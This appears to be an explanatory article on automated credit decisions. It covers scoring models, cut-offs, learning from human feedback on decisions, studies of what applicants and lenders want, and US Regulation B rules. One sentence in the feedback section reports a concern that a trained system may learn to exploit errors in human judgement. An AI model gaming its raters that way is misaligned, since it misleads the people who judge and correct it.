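# What affected people want from automated credit decisions, and what feedback on individual decisions fails to specify

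## How is a credit decision automated, and what is feedback on decisions?

A lender automates a credit decision when it applies a fixed procedure to an applicant's data to approve the application, reject it or set a price, with little or no judgement by staff in the individual case. The procedure usually combines a statistical estimate of whether the applicant will repay with conditions the lender has written down. A *decision* is the outcome for one applicant, while a *rule* is the whole mapping from applicants' data to decisions, such as a points table, a decision tree or a machine-learning model with a cut-off.

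Lenders design rules for deciding credit applications, but a rejected applicant knows the decision in her own case and rarely learns how the lender treated anyone else. Machine-learning researchers can train a system on people's judgements of its individual outputs, which raises the question of how much of what applicants want such training could build into a lending rule.

### One application, step by step

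Suppose Ben wants to borrow $5,000. He enters his income, his job and the amount on a form. Half of his income already goes to debt payments. The lender requests his file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of borrowing and repayment from many lenders. The file lists his accounts, their balances and any missed payments. He opened his oldest account two years ago. Software combines the form and the file into one row of numbers. If the bureau has put a stranger's missed payment in Ben's file, the mistake enters this row and carries through every later step.

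A model turns the row into a probability of default, the chance that Ben will fail to repay within a set period. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), define credit scoring by its purpose: to establish whether a customer's risk of arrears or default is low enough to make lending worthwhile. The model gets its parameters from past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. In logistic regression, a long-established method, the software multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results into a score z, and converts the score into a probability:

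p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If Ben's score is −1.73, his probability of default is about 15%. Newer models often use decision trees, which sort applicants by thresholds such as an income of £50,000. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it.

In either case, the model learns from records of repayment. Its training does not account for whether anyone would find the resulting decisions fair. The records are also incomplete, because a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to.

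The lender uses a cut-off to turn a probability of default into a decision. Suppose it earns $8 on every $100 that a borrower repays and loses $60 on every $100 that goes into default. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when 8(1 − p) = 60p, or when p is just under 12%. At 15%, it would expect to lose $2.20 on each $100 it lent to Ben. The cut-off is still a business choice, and a lender that wanted to grow quickly might accept applicants at 15% without changing the model.

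Lenders also apply policy rules, which are written conditions that an applicant must meet whatever the model's estimate, such as a minimum age or a cap on debt payments as a share of income. Belton and colleagues point out that risk of delinquency is likely to be just one factor in lenders' criteria. If Ben's lender caps debt payments at 45% of income, he also fails on that ground, and even lowering his default risk to 5% would not by itself get him the loan.

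Finally, the lender tells Ben the outcome. If it rejects him, US law requires it to send an adverse action notice, which states the reasons. Ben's notice might list debt payments that are too high for his income and a credit history that is too short. He could not work out from those reasons where the cut-off is, or whether the lender approved someone with a record much like his.

### Machine learning and language models in lending in 2026

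As far as surveys can show, most models that score applicants use established methods. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 54% of respondents were piloting or fully using AI in credit risk and underwriting. Firms volunteered to take part, so the figure probably overrepresents AI enthusiasts. The centre names credit underwriting as a common use of classical machine learning, which ranges from logistic regression and boosted trees to neural networks.

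AI adoption rates are a poor guide to how lenders make decisions. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (European Banking Authority, 2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, but it counts uses ranging from credit scoring to preparing meeting minutes. It is also unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from European banking supervisors.

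Between May and August 2025, European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. None reported using generative AI for it. The ECB's summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), gives the banks' reasons as development time, cost and trustworthiness. The banks mainly used models built from decision trees, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. They often automated decisions on small retail loans. For other loans, the model supported a human decision, although at some banks the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample, and the workshops took place more than a year ago.

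Language models have spread faster in the work around credit decisions than in the decisions themselves. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that 196 UK financial firms reported to the Bank of England and the FCA, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Yet no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes. In a typical application, a US bank used agents to cut the compliance review of a small-business loan application from eight to ten hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Supporting work may be getting harder to separate from the decision in business lending, where banks let AI score borrowers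 and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, as PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports.

### Feedback on decisions

A rule can learn from past repayment and from people's judgements. Feedback on decisions means ratings of single decisions, or comparisons between decisions, that a developer uses to train or correct a rule. Some of the banks in the European workshops already used a modest form of this feedback. During testing, their experts, who were bank staff and not applicants, acted on a model's outputs and passed their own assessments back so that developers could adjust the model before release.

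The best-known use of such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) contrast it with conventional reinforcement learning, in which a designer has to specify the objective in advance. Many objectives are hard to specify, and a designer who substitutes something measurable may end up with a system that scores well on the measure but misses its purpose. With human feedback, people define the objective and refine it during training. This is attractive for lending because someone who cannot define fair treatment may still recognise an unfair rejection. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues also report a concern that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

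The simplest form of feedback is a rating of one decision. A rater sees Ben's data and his rejection, then marks the decision as acceptable or not, or scores it from 1 to 5. Scores from different raters are hard to combine, since a strict rater's 3 may express the same view as a lenient rater's 4. A rating also mixes the rater's opinion of Ben with their opinion of how generous the lender should be.

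A pairwise comparison avoids the scale. The rater sees Ben beside Ana, who spends 30% of her income on debt payments and whose oldest account is eight years old. The rater might judge that the lender should treat Ana at least as well as Ben. Most people find this easier than choosing a number, but it conveys less, because it doesn't show whether the rater thinks both should get the loan or neither should. Kaufmann and colleagues list other kinds of feedback, including rankings, corrections and natural language. In natural language, a rater can comment on the rule as well as the individual case, for example by writing "a short credit history should not count against young people."

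Developers commonly start by fitting a reward model, a function that scores each option so that the scores match the feedback as closely as possible. They then train the system to choose options with high scores. Keeping these stages separate lets them test the reward model before using it. For a lender, the second stage could simply be approving every applicant above some score. Other algorithms use pairs of applicants to constrain the decision rule without first fitting a score.

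### From comparisons to scores

The standard bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each option i a score s_i. The probability that a rater prefers option i to option j is then

P(i over j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The right-hand side is the same curve as in logistic regression, with the difference between the two scores in place of z. If Ana's score is 2 and Ben's is 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should put Ana first. The probability is 0.5 when their scores are equal and approaches 1 as Ana's lead grows.

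To fit the model, the developer starts with the raters' answers and looks for the scores that make those answers most probable. If 80 of 100 raters put Ana ahead of Ben, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The developer can't tell from this gap why the raters split. It could come from 100 hesitant raters who were each 80% likely to choose Ana, or from 80 who were certain about Ana and 20 who were equally certain about Ben.

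With more than two applicants, the model assumes that odds multiply across comparisons, which may not hold in the data. Suppose raters prefer Ana to a third applicant by 60 to 40, and the third applicant to Ben by 80 to 20. Multiplying the odds, 1.5 times 4, gives 6 to 1, so raters should choose Ana over Ben about 86% of the time. If only 70% do, no set of scores fits all three results, and the fitting procedure produces a compromise among them.

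The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to everyone's score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore rank applicants but cannot set the cut-off for approval, which the lender has to get from somewhere else. The lender must also score applicants whom no rater has seen. For that, the developer makes the score a function of the data, such as a weighted sum of income, debts and account age, and fits the weights instead of a separate score for each person. The developer then has to choose which data to use as inputs.

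### Decisions, pairs, rules and processes

People can want different kinds of things from a lender, and feedback on decisions addresses some better than others. Some wants concern a single decision. For example, Ben may want the lender to use his correct income, and someone with the right documents can check whether it did without looking at any other applicant. Belton and colleagues distinguish errors in the input data, such as a wrong income, from flaws in the decision logic, such as failing to use relevant information. Either may affect Ben, but correcting his file fixes only the data error, and flawed logic will produce the same mistake for the next applicant like him.

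Other wants concern pairs of decisions. Suppose two people with nearly identical records apply on the same day, and the lender approves one and rejects the other. Each decision might look defensible alone, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two.

A rule-level property can't be determined from a single decision or a single pair of decisions. For example, if a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.70, and computing it takes all 200 outcomes. Stability over time is also a rule-level property. If a rule changes every month, it can treat each month's applicants consistently, but someone who spent half a year working towards the old threshold may still miss the new one. Some requirements are only partly rule-level. "A higher income should never hurt an applicant" is a claim about every possible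 pair of applicants who differ only in income. One pair that violates it is enough to refute it, but pairs that satisfy it prove it only if they cover every possibility.

An automated credit decision also involves a process around the rule, which determines who can correct a file, whether an employee can reverse a rejection, and who checks the outcomes and how often. Two lenders could apply the same rule to the same applicants and reach identical decisions, yet only one might let Ben show that a missed payment was not his. Practice varies a good deal at this level. About two-thirds of the firms that answered the CCAF survey were not monitoring their AI for bias.

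### Two rules that agree on four applicants

A lending rule can be much simpler than the one applied to Ben, with only a single condition. For example, Rule A approves an applicant if debt payments are at most 40% of income, and Rule B approves an applicant if the oldest account is at least 5 years old. Ana, Ben and two other people, Chloe and Dev, apply.

| Applicant | Debt payments as a share of income | Age of oldest account | Rule A | Rule B |
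|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 8 years | approve | approve |
| Chloe | 35% | 6 years | approve | approve |
| Ben | 50% | 2 years | reject | reject |
| Dev | 55% | 3 years | reject | reject |

Rule A does not use the length of an applicant's credit history and Rule B does not use the amount an applicant owes, but the two rules give the same decisions for these four applicants.

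## What do loan applicants and the public want from automated credit decisions?

Ben fails both Rule A and Rule B, but he might think one is fairer. Under Rule A he could get the loan by cutting his debt payments from 50% to 40% of his income, while under Rule B he would have to wait three years for his oldest account to age. He might also care whether a person looked at his application, whether the lender gave reasons, and whether he could dispute the result. Researchers have studied these preferences mainly by describing fictional loan applications to online survey panels and asking how fair or acceptable the applicant's treatment is.

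### Human and automated decisions

When people consider in general terms who should decide, they tend to prefer a human. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the US in 2025 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They randomly assigned each participant to consider mortgages, hiring, medical insurance or prison sentencing. In the mortgage setting, a company charges a high or low interest rate depending on the applicant's risk of default. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for employees to judge that risk, and how acceptable for an automated system to do so.

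In the mortgage group, 72.5% of participants found human judgement at least somewhat acceptable, compared with 46.2% for automated judgement. The gap was about as wide in hiring (75.8% against 44.3%), but there was almost none in medical insurance (49% against 48%), so participants were not averse to automation in every domain.

In their written answers, people in the mortgage group said that an employee could look beyond a thin credit file. Young adults, immigrants and gig workers may have short credit histories, as Ben does, without being bad risks. An employee could also recognise that someone with a poor record was now in a better position. But participants also worried that prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas could influence employees, and some expected software to be faster and more impartial. One wrote that an automated system "is not racist", while another expected it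 to learn discrimination from past lending.

These participants rated two ideas without seeing any assessments, so those who preferred the employee may have assumed that the employee would make fewer mistakes. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) removed that possibility by giving the human and the machine the same record of right and wrong predictions. They recruited 179 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them ten loan applicants. Some participants were told that a credit analyst had predicted whether each applicant would repay, and others that a statistical model had. For each applicant, participants read a short profile and the prediction, guessed whether the prediction was right, and then learned whether the applicant had repaid. Eight of the ten had repaid, but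 the analyst or model had wrongly predicted that four of those eight would default. In one version of the experiment, those four were two men and two women. In the other, they were all women.

Participants who believed they were judging a model rated its predictions as less fair, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). They also found the predictions harder to understand, although the information was the same. The largest difference, about half a standard deviation, was in whether they thought their own bank should use the assessor.

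Participants rated the analyst and the model similarly until the first error, after which the ratings diverged. The first error also lowered the model's fairness rating more than the analyst's when all the errors affected women, but the difference was not statistically significant when the errors affected both sexes. Two participants called the analyst fair even after the analyst had predicted default for all five women in the set.

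Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, found the opposite preference. They recruited 200 people through Prolific and analysed 196 responses. Each participant read about two people whose loan applications a lender had rejected. They told half the participants that an automated system had made the decision and half that a person had. Everyone received the same explanation, which listed the applicant's data, ranked the factors by importance and gave three changes that would each have led to approval.

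Participants rated the automated lender higher than the human lender on informational fairness (3.68 versus 3.47 out of 5), which is whether applicants get adequate information about a decision and the reasons for it. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The preference for automation came from participants who knew more about AI, and the rest showed no significant preference. Several participants wrote that a system that uses only numbers leaves no room for subjectivity.

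The three studies differ in several ways that could account for their results.

| | Bosri and colleagues | Mok and colleagues | Schoeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants judged | human and automated assessment in general | ten predictions about repayment | two rejections |
| Errors shown | none | four in ten predictions | none |
| Explanation given | none | none | factors, their ranking and changes that would have led to approval |
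| Main rating | acceptability | fairness, clarity and suitability for real use | adequacy of information |
| Higher rating | human | human | automated |

Visible errors are the most likely explanation for the conflict between Mok's results and Schoeffer's. Mok's participants had no clear preference until they saw a mistake, and Schoeffer's never saw one. The two teams also measured different things, and a participant could think the automated lender gave better explanations without thinking its decisions were fairer. The samples may matter too, since Schoeffer's participants had an average age of 26 and 42% were students, while Mok's had an average age over 40.

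Bosri's participants saw no errors and still preferred employees, so errors cannot fully explain the preference. Participants may have imagined errors, or rating the two options together may have increased the difference between the ratings. None of the three experiments varied both errors and explanations, so the question remains open.

The results still matter for feedback on decisions, because raters who know that a model made the decisions may judge its mistakes more harshly than an analyst's. If a lender trained a rule on those ratings, the rule would partly reflect the raters' view of machines.

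### Explanations, appeals and human oversight

People may want a person involved in a credit decision without wanting that person to make it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 267 Prolific participants and a story about Kim, who applies online for a loan and learns a few hours later that the bank has rejected the application. The researchers wrote 24 versions of the story, which differed in four respects:

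- **Explanation.** The bank either gave no reasons or stated how much each factor had counted. In the second case it added counterfactual explanations, which are statements of what would have had to differ in the application for the decision to change.
- **Human oversight.** The process was either fully automated or included a bank employee who checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence.
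- **Contestability**, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it revoked. Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to be assessed by the same process, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide afresh on the existing information.
- **Stakes.** The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Explanations substantially raised ratings of informational fairness, accounting for 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, which concerns how the bank reached its decision, and accounted for 14% of the corresponding variation in those ratings. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The researchers calculated that their data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The purpose of the loan made no detectable difference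 to these effects.

Procedural fairness was also the better predictor of how fair participants found the process overall. This is evidence in favour of appeals, but each participant gave all the ratings in one sitting, which tends to make the ratings correlate.

Participants did not feel that an appeal gave Kim a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human reviewer. They also rated Kim's influence over the outcome well below zero, even with an appeal. They gave the two kinds of appeal similar ratings for procedural fairness, but found the process more ethical when a person conducted the review.

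The result on human oversight seems to conflict with the written comments, in which 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement. Many of them already had a version of the story with an employee in the process, but that employee worked in the background and saw only doubtful cases. In the comments, 47 participants wanted applicants to be able to discuss their case with someone. A lender could therefore satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" without giving applicants the human contact they want. Other participants saw a disadvantage in involving people, and 47 mentioned the speed of an automated process as an advantage. In an exploratory analysis, oversight slightly lowered ratings of consistency and freedom from bias.

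Demand for explanations was more straightforward. Of the 133 participants whose version contained no explanation, 115 asked for details of how the bank had used the information or why it had rejected Kim, and 34 wanted the bank to suggest what Kim could do instead. Of the 134 who did get an explanation, 51 still wanted to know more about the process or the algorithm, although 23 warned that more detail could make the explanation harder to follow. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, also report evidence that the public wants a right to an explanation after an unsuccessful credit application, and they argue for putting that right into law.

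The best form of explanation is less clear. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles: the influence of each factor, the changes that would have altered the decision, a similar past case, and statistics about people like the applicant. In one online experiment, each of 325 participants saw a single style or no explanation, across loans, insurance and other settings. The setting affected ratings so much that it hid any effect of style. In another experiment, 65 people saw all four styles for the same person, and the style affected how just they found the decision. Real applicants usually see one explanation from one lender, so they may not notice that a better one was possible. More information may not help people even when they want it. Belton and colleagues found that it can impair their ability to challenge errors.

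Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a rejected home loan. Nearly half (28) named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten objected to the use of AI. These objections are to how the decision is made, so correcting an applicant's file would not resolve them.

### Individual circumstances and personal data

Some people object to the basic method of credit scoring. Binns and colleagues asked 19 people in a small UK city to think aloud in interviews about fictional automated decisions, including loans. Several disliked the use of statistics about other people to judge an individual. One complained that it was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Every scoring model judges people this way, so better data or a more accurate model would not resolve the complaint.

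Interviewees were more comfortable with predictions based on an applicant's own conduct. One agreed with a rejection because the applicant already had debts and had "proven not to be able to pay it back". They also distinguished between things people can and cannot change. One thought it right to reject someone for a £5,000 loan and tell them that £2,000 more income would have secured it. Others objected to decisions that depended on gender or place of birth. A few worried that people who knew how an algorithm worked would learn to game it.

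Another common complaint was that the lender had left something out. For example, interviewees wanted to know why a borrower had failed to repay, since illness might have been the cause. Yurrita's participants were divided. In their comments, 44 welcomed a standard process that treats everyone alike and 39 thought an algorithm would remove human bias, while 17 wanted the bank to consider personal circumstances.

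These wishes can conflict. Suppose Ben's oldest account is only two years old because he recently moved to the country, and an employee waives Rule B's five-year requirement for him. Dev's oldest account is three years old. If Dev also moved recently but nobody asks him, the lender has helped Ben but treated a similar applicant worse. To be consistent, the lender would have to ask every applicant whether they moved recently and decide in advance how much the answer counts. That would mean collecting more personal data and writing a more complicated rule.

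People do not welcome every kind of extra data. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* reports a 2019 UK experiment run with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Participants in the role of bankers chose between two strategies for assessing loan applicants. Bank A used financial information such as salary and debt, and earned the banker £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information, and earned the banker £6.50. Each of 1,828 other participants, called spectators, could then move money between two bankers who had chosen differently. The researchers carried out one in five of these decisions with real payments.

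Spectators given the neutral description of Bank B moved an average of 28p from banker B to banker A, less than the 75p that would have given both £5.75. Only 17.5% took more than 75p from banker B, and 28.5% moved money to banker B. The Behavioural Insights Team takes the 17.5% as a sign that people view algorithmic loan decisions negatively, but this is weak evidence. Bank B also used more personal data and paid more, so spectators could have objected to either.

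The researchers gave other spectators one of three longer descriptions of Bank B. In the first, Bank B used information that might be linked to gender, such as occupation, and so might offer different credit to men and women. The second made the same point about ethnicity and added postcodes to the examples. In the third, Bank B used social media data and might offer different credit to people with a smaller presence online. Average transfers to banker A rose to 62p, 63p and 76p respectively, and the share of spectators who took more than 75p from banker B nearly doubled, to 33%. The differences among the three versions were not statistically significant.

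Each description mentioned both the data and the unequal credit that might follow, so the experiment cannot show whether spectators objected to the use of the data or to the unequal credit. Their objection was also moderate. Spectators who had read the neutral description moved 127p more than before when the researchers asked about a bank that avoided UK tax. The three uses of data produced about a third of that increase, though the tax question involved no real money.

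### Accuracy and group differences

Spectators were more tolerant of Bank B when the researchers asked them to suppose that its techniques made better predictions and to reconsider their choice. The average transfer fell to between 44p and 49p with the three longer descriptions, and to about zero with the neutral one. These revisions were hypothetical, but they are consistent with Bosri's survey, which included direct questions about trade-offs between accuracy and other aims.

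Bosri's participants were asked to choose among four systems, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise accurate to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. In the mortgage group, 75% chose one of the two more accurate systems, including 43% who chose the one with the strongest favouritism. Many considered inaccuracy itself unfair, since a low-risk borrower might pay too much. Some also thought favouring one group was less harmful than marginalising another. The researchers point out that the consequences are much the same. If a lender has money for 60 loans, giving more of them to one group leaves fewer for everyone else.

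The researchers asked about brunettes to avoid words with negative connotations, which could have led participants to give the answer that looks best, but hair colour lacks the history that ethnicity and sex have in lending. Participants also had to accept a highly inaccurate system to avoid any favouritism, and few lenders are likely to face so stark a choice. The answers therefore don't show that three-quarters of the public would accept racial bias in mortgages for a small gain in accuracy.

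On this reading, the British and American results are compatible. People objected to unequal credit for men and women when nobody had told them of any benefit, but they tolerated favouritism towards an arbitrary group when the alternative was wrong decisions for nearly everyone. Both preferences are about whole rules, so people could not have expressed them by rating Ben's rejection alone.

### The effect of a person's own outcome

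Yurrita and colleagues asked participants about Kim rather than themselves because people tend to think a process is fairer when it benefits them. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) studied this tendency in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* by giving participants a stake in the result. They recruited 809 US workers on Mechanical Turk to play small-business owners in a lending game. The game randomly assigned each player a credit score and a red or blue group. Players started with 600 coins, which they could exchange for real money at the end. In each of up to ten rounds, they could pay 50 coins to apply for a loan, and an approval earned them 100 coins. They also saw how many simulated applicants from each group the bank's AI system had approved. They could quit at any time after the first round.

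Players faced one of two systems, with these chances of approval:

| | High credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, both groups | 70% | 30% |
| Unequal treatment, red group | 90% | 40% |
| Unequal treatment, blue group | 50% | 20% |

Overall, players did not rate the unequal system as significantly less fair than the equal one, but their ratings depended on whether it favoured their group. Players in the disadvantaged blue group rated the unequal system 0.68 points lower, on a scale from 6 to 30, than players under the equal system rated theirs, and applied in about 0.7 fewer rounds. Players in the favoured red group gave slightly higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. These effects are small. As an exception to the general pattern, the higher a player's credit score, the more unequal treatment lowered their rating of the system.

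Quitting is a poor measure of what players thought was fair, because they could have quit based on their expected winnings alone. A player with a low score and a 30% chance of approval won back an average of 30 coins for every 50 spent, losing 20 coins a round even under equal treatment. On average, a high scorer in the blue group broke even, while one in the red group gained 40 coins a round.

In a second experiment, Gemalmaz and Yin separated the two motives. They put every player in the red group, kept that group's chances at 70% and 30%, and changed only the blue group's. Players' willingness to keep applying depended mainly on their own chances, but how the blue group was treated affected how fair they thought the system was. Continued applications are therefore weak evidence that applicants accept a lender's rule. Someone with no other source of credit may keep applying to a lender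 they consider unfair.

This complicates collecting feedback from applicants. Ben knows his own case better than any outsider, but his rating of the decision will depend partly on whether he got the loan. An outside rater has no personal interest in the outcome, but also has nothing to lose if the rule is bad.

### Survey panels and people refused credit

None of these seven studies recruited people because a lender had rejected them. Among the British spectators, 47% had applied for a bank loan at some time, as had six of the 19 people Binns and colleagues interviewed and about a quarter of those in their online experiments. Bosri and colleagues did not know which of their participants had experienced the decisions they were judging.

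The researchers' recruitment methods also left out some applicants. Mok and colleagues accepted only experienced Mechanical Turk workers with high approval ratings. The Behavioural Insights Team excluded spectators using mobile devices, and about a third of those who started dropped out, most of them on an opening page that asked for an email address. People who manage their finances on a phone and are wary of sharing data would be unlikely to appear in the results, though they may have strong views about lenders that use social media data.

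Reading about Kim also differs from being refused money for a deposit or an overdue bill. Participants can weigh speed against human contact at leisure, but a rejected applicant may need an answer that week. The lending game, with a maximum payment of $4.80, recreated only a small part of this pressure. Its results suggest that people with something at stake attend more closely to their own prospects, but they cannot show how people would rank an explanation, an appeal and a second chance after a real refusal.

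With those limits, the wish for an explanation has the broadest support, from a controlled experiment, participants' own comments and the evidence of Lui and colleagues. The wish for an appeal rests mainly on Yurrita's experiment, where the option to appeal had a large effect. The objection to data that may produce different credit for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, comes from a single experiment, but one with a large sample and real payments. Support for human decision-makers is less certain because it varies with study design.

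It is harder to judge how much people want consistent treatment. Participants praised it in their comments, but the most direct test was the lending game, in which applicants with equal scores had different chances depending on their group's colour. Players as a whole did not rate that system as significantly less fair, even though they could see both groups' results in every round.

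## What do lenders and regulators want from a credit rule?

Lenders and regulators can examine every decision made under a rule, so they can ask for things an applicant could not check, such as similar approval rates for men and women. But their priorities differ, and even employees of the same bank may disagree about what makes a rule fair.

### Loan officers and data scientists

Loan officers tend to look for unfairness in individual applications, and data scientists in group statistics. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli et al., 2022) reports this difference from workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from a bank in Italy. The groups met separately, for two hours in September 2020 and two more that November. In the first workshop, each group examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications and the decision on each. The data covered 26 features, including age,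 income, the purpose of the loan and years with the bank. Participants chose how to look for unfairness, and the researchers answered their questions with charts.

The officers cared most about whether an applicant could afford the loan. One asked why someone who could afford the payments should get a different decision on a loan for a car than on one for healthcare. The officers wanted software to support their decisions rather than make them, because an employee in a small town may know things about a customer that aren't in any database.

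The data scientists rarely mentioned individual treatment. One asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" They preferred group fairness metrics, which compare a rule's outcomes or error rates across groups, and they wanted people to check a model before the bank adopted it.

The two groups also agreed on a good deal. Both asked for approval rates by applicant characteristics, thought it unfair for a model to use gender or citizenship, and liked comparing individual applications. The officers sometimes disagreed among themselves about what the statistics meant. One thought a gap of about ten percentage points between the rejection rates of citizens and non-citizens was "not so small". Another saw nothing unusual in citizens' higher approval rate, because citizens usually earn more.

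An affordability test shows how the two approaches can conflict. Suppose a lender approves anyone who would have money left each month after living costs, existing debts and the new payment. Ben earns $3,000 a month, spends $1,300 on living costs and $1,500 on debts, and would pay $160 for the new loan. He would have $40 left, so he passes, whatever the loan is for. If 60 of 100 citizens pass and only 42 of 100 non-citizens do, an officer reviewing the files would find that the lender had applied the test correctly every time, while a data scientist would find an 18-point gap in approval rates. Both findings are correct, but the lender still has to decide whether the gap is acceptable.

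The researchers then built a prototype for investigating fairness and tested it in one-hour sessions with eight loan officers and nine data scientists. One component let users define their own metrics. Seven data scientists said they would use it, mainly to add metrics the software lacked. Four loan officers said they would use it too, but to calculate affordability for each applicant and make it a condition of approval. These officers thought about fairness case by case, yet they asked to write a criterion into the rule. If they had only rated decisions, a developer would have had to infer that criterion from their ratings.

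Five of the eight officers had trouble with the idea of a model's target (the outcome it predicts), and four had trouble with the idea of a sensitive feature. Officers would therefore need some training before they could specify a rule this way. All the participants worked for one bank, which helped recruit them, so staff at other lenders may have different priorities.

### Banks and their supervisors

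Banks and supervisors both want automated decisions to be explainable, but they disagree about how much needs explaining. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, found this disagreement when they interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two Dutch supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit risk and the detection of money laundering. They recommended distinguishing the explanation of a model from the explanation of the wider system in which a bank uses it.

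A bank might be able to explain exactly how its model calculated the probability of default for Ben's original application, but that would not explain why the bank chose its cut-off or set a separate cap on debt payments.

What counts as an explanation also depends on who needs it. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, defined explainability as "the degree to which the bank can understand" how data and variables inform its credit decisions. A bank could meet that definition without telling applicants anything. It might know how much its model penalises short credit histories, yet mention only Ben's debts in his rejection letter.

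### United States: reasons for a rejection

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to send adverse action notices. Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. A lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it rejects the application, the notice must either give the specific reasons or explain how to request them.

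Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply tell Ben that he failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. It must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually used. But the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against him. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long he would need to stay.

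The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. A lender with a points table can compare Ben's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Alternatively, it can compare them with the average for all applicants. Suppose the figures are these:

| Factor | Ben's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
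|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Time in job | 12 | 15 | 20 |

The rule and the decision are the same under both methods, but Ben's largest shortfall is 15 points by the first, for the age of his oldest account, and 20 points by the second, for his debt payments. If the lender listed the largest shortfall first, a notice based on the first method would begin with something he can only wait for, while one based on the second would begin with something he can start to change.

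Other duties depend on where the lender got its information. If a lender rejects someone partly because of a consumer report, it must name the company that supplied the report, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Ben would then know where to dispute a missed payment that was not his. PYMNTS also notes that an applicant's rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it.

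### United States: limits on the rule

Regulation B also contains rule-level specifications, which are requirements for the whole credit rule. The simplest are banned inputs. A lender may not use race, religion, national origin or sex to assess whether someone is likely to repay.

A scoring system may use age if it is statistically sound, which includes periodic revalidation, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender gives 5 points to applicants under 30, 15 to those aged 30 to 44, 25 to those aged 45 to 61, and 20 to everyone older. This breaks the rule because the oldest group gets five points too few. Yet a 70-year-old with a good record might still get the loan, and a person rating the decision to approve her would have no reason to object, even though the violation is clear from the points table.

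Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised an *effects test*, or disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The old commentary gave the example of requiring a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. If 80 of 100 men and 56 of 100 women met the minimum, the women's approval rate would be 0.70 times the men's. The lender could defend the minimum by showing that it was related to creditworthiness, but could still lose if another practice would have met the same business need about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

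This test applied to a practice's effect on a group, regardless of the lender's intention. An individual woman's file would show only that her income was too low.

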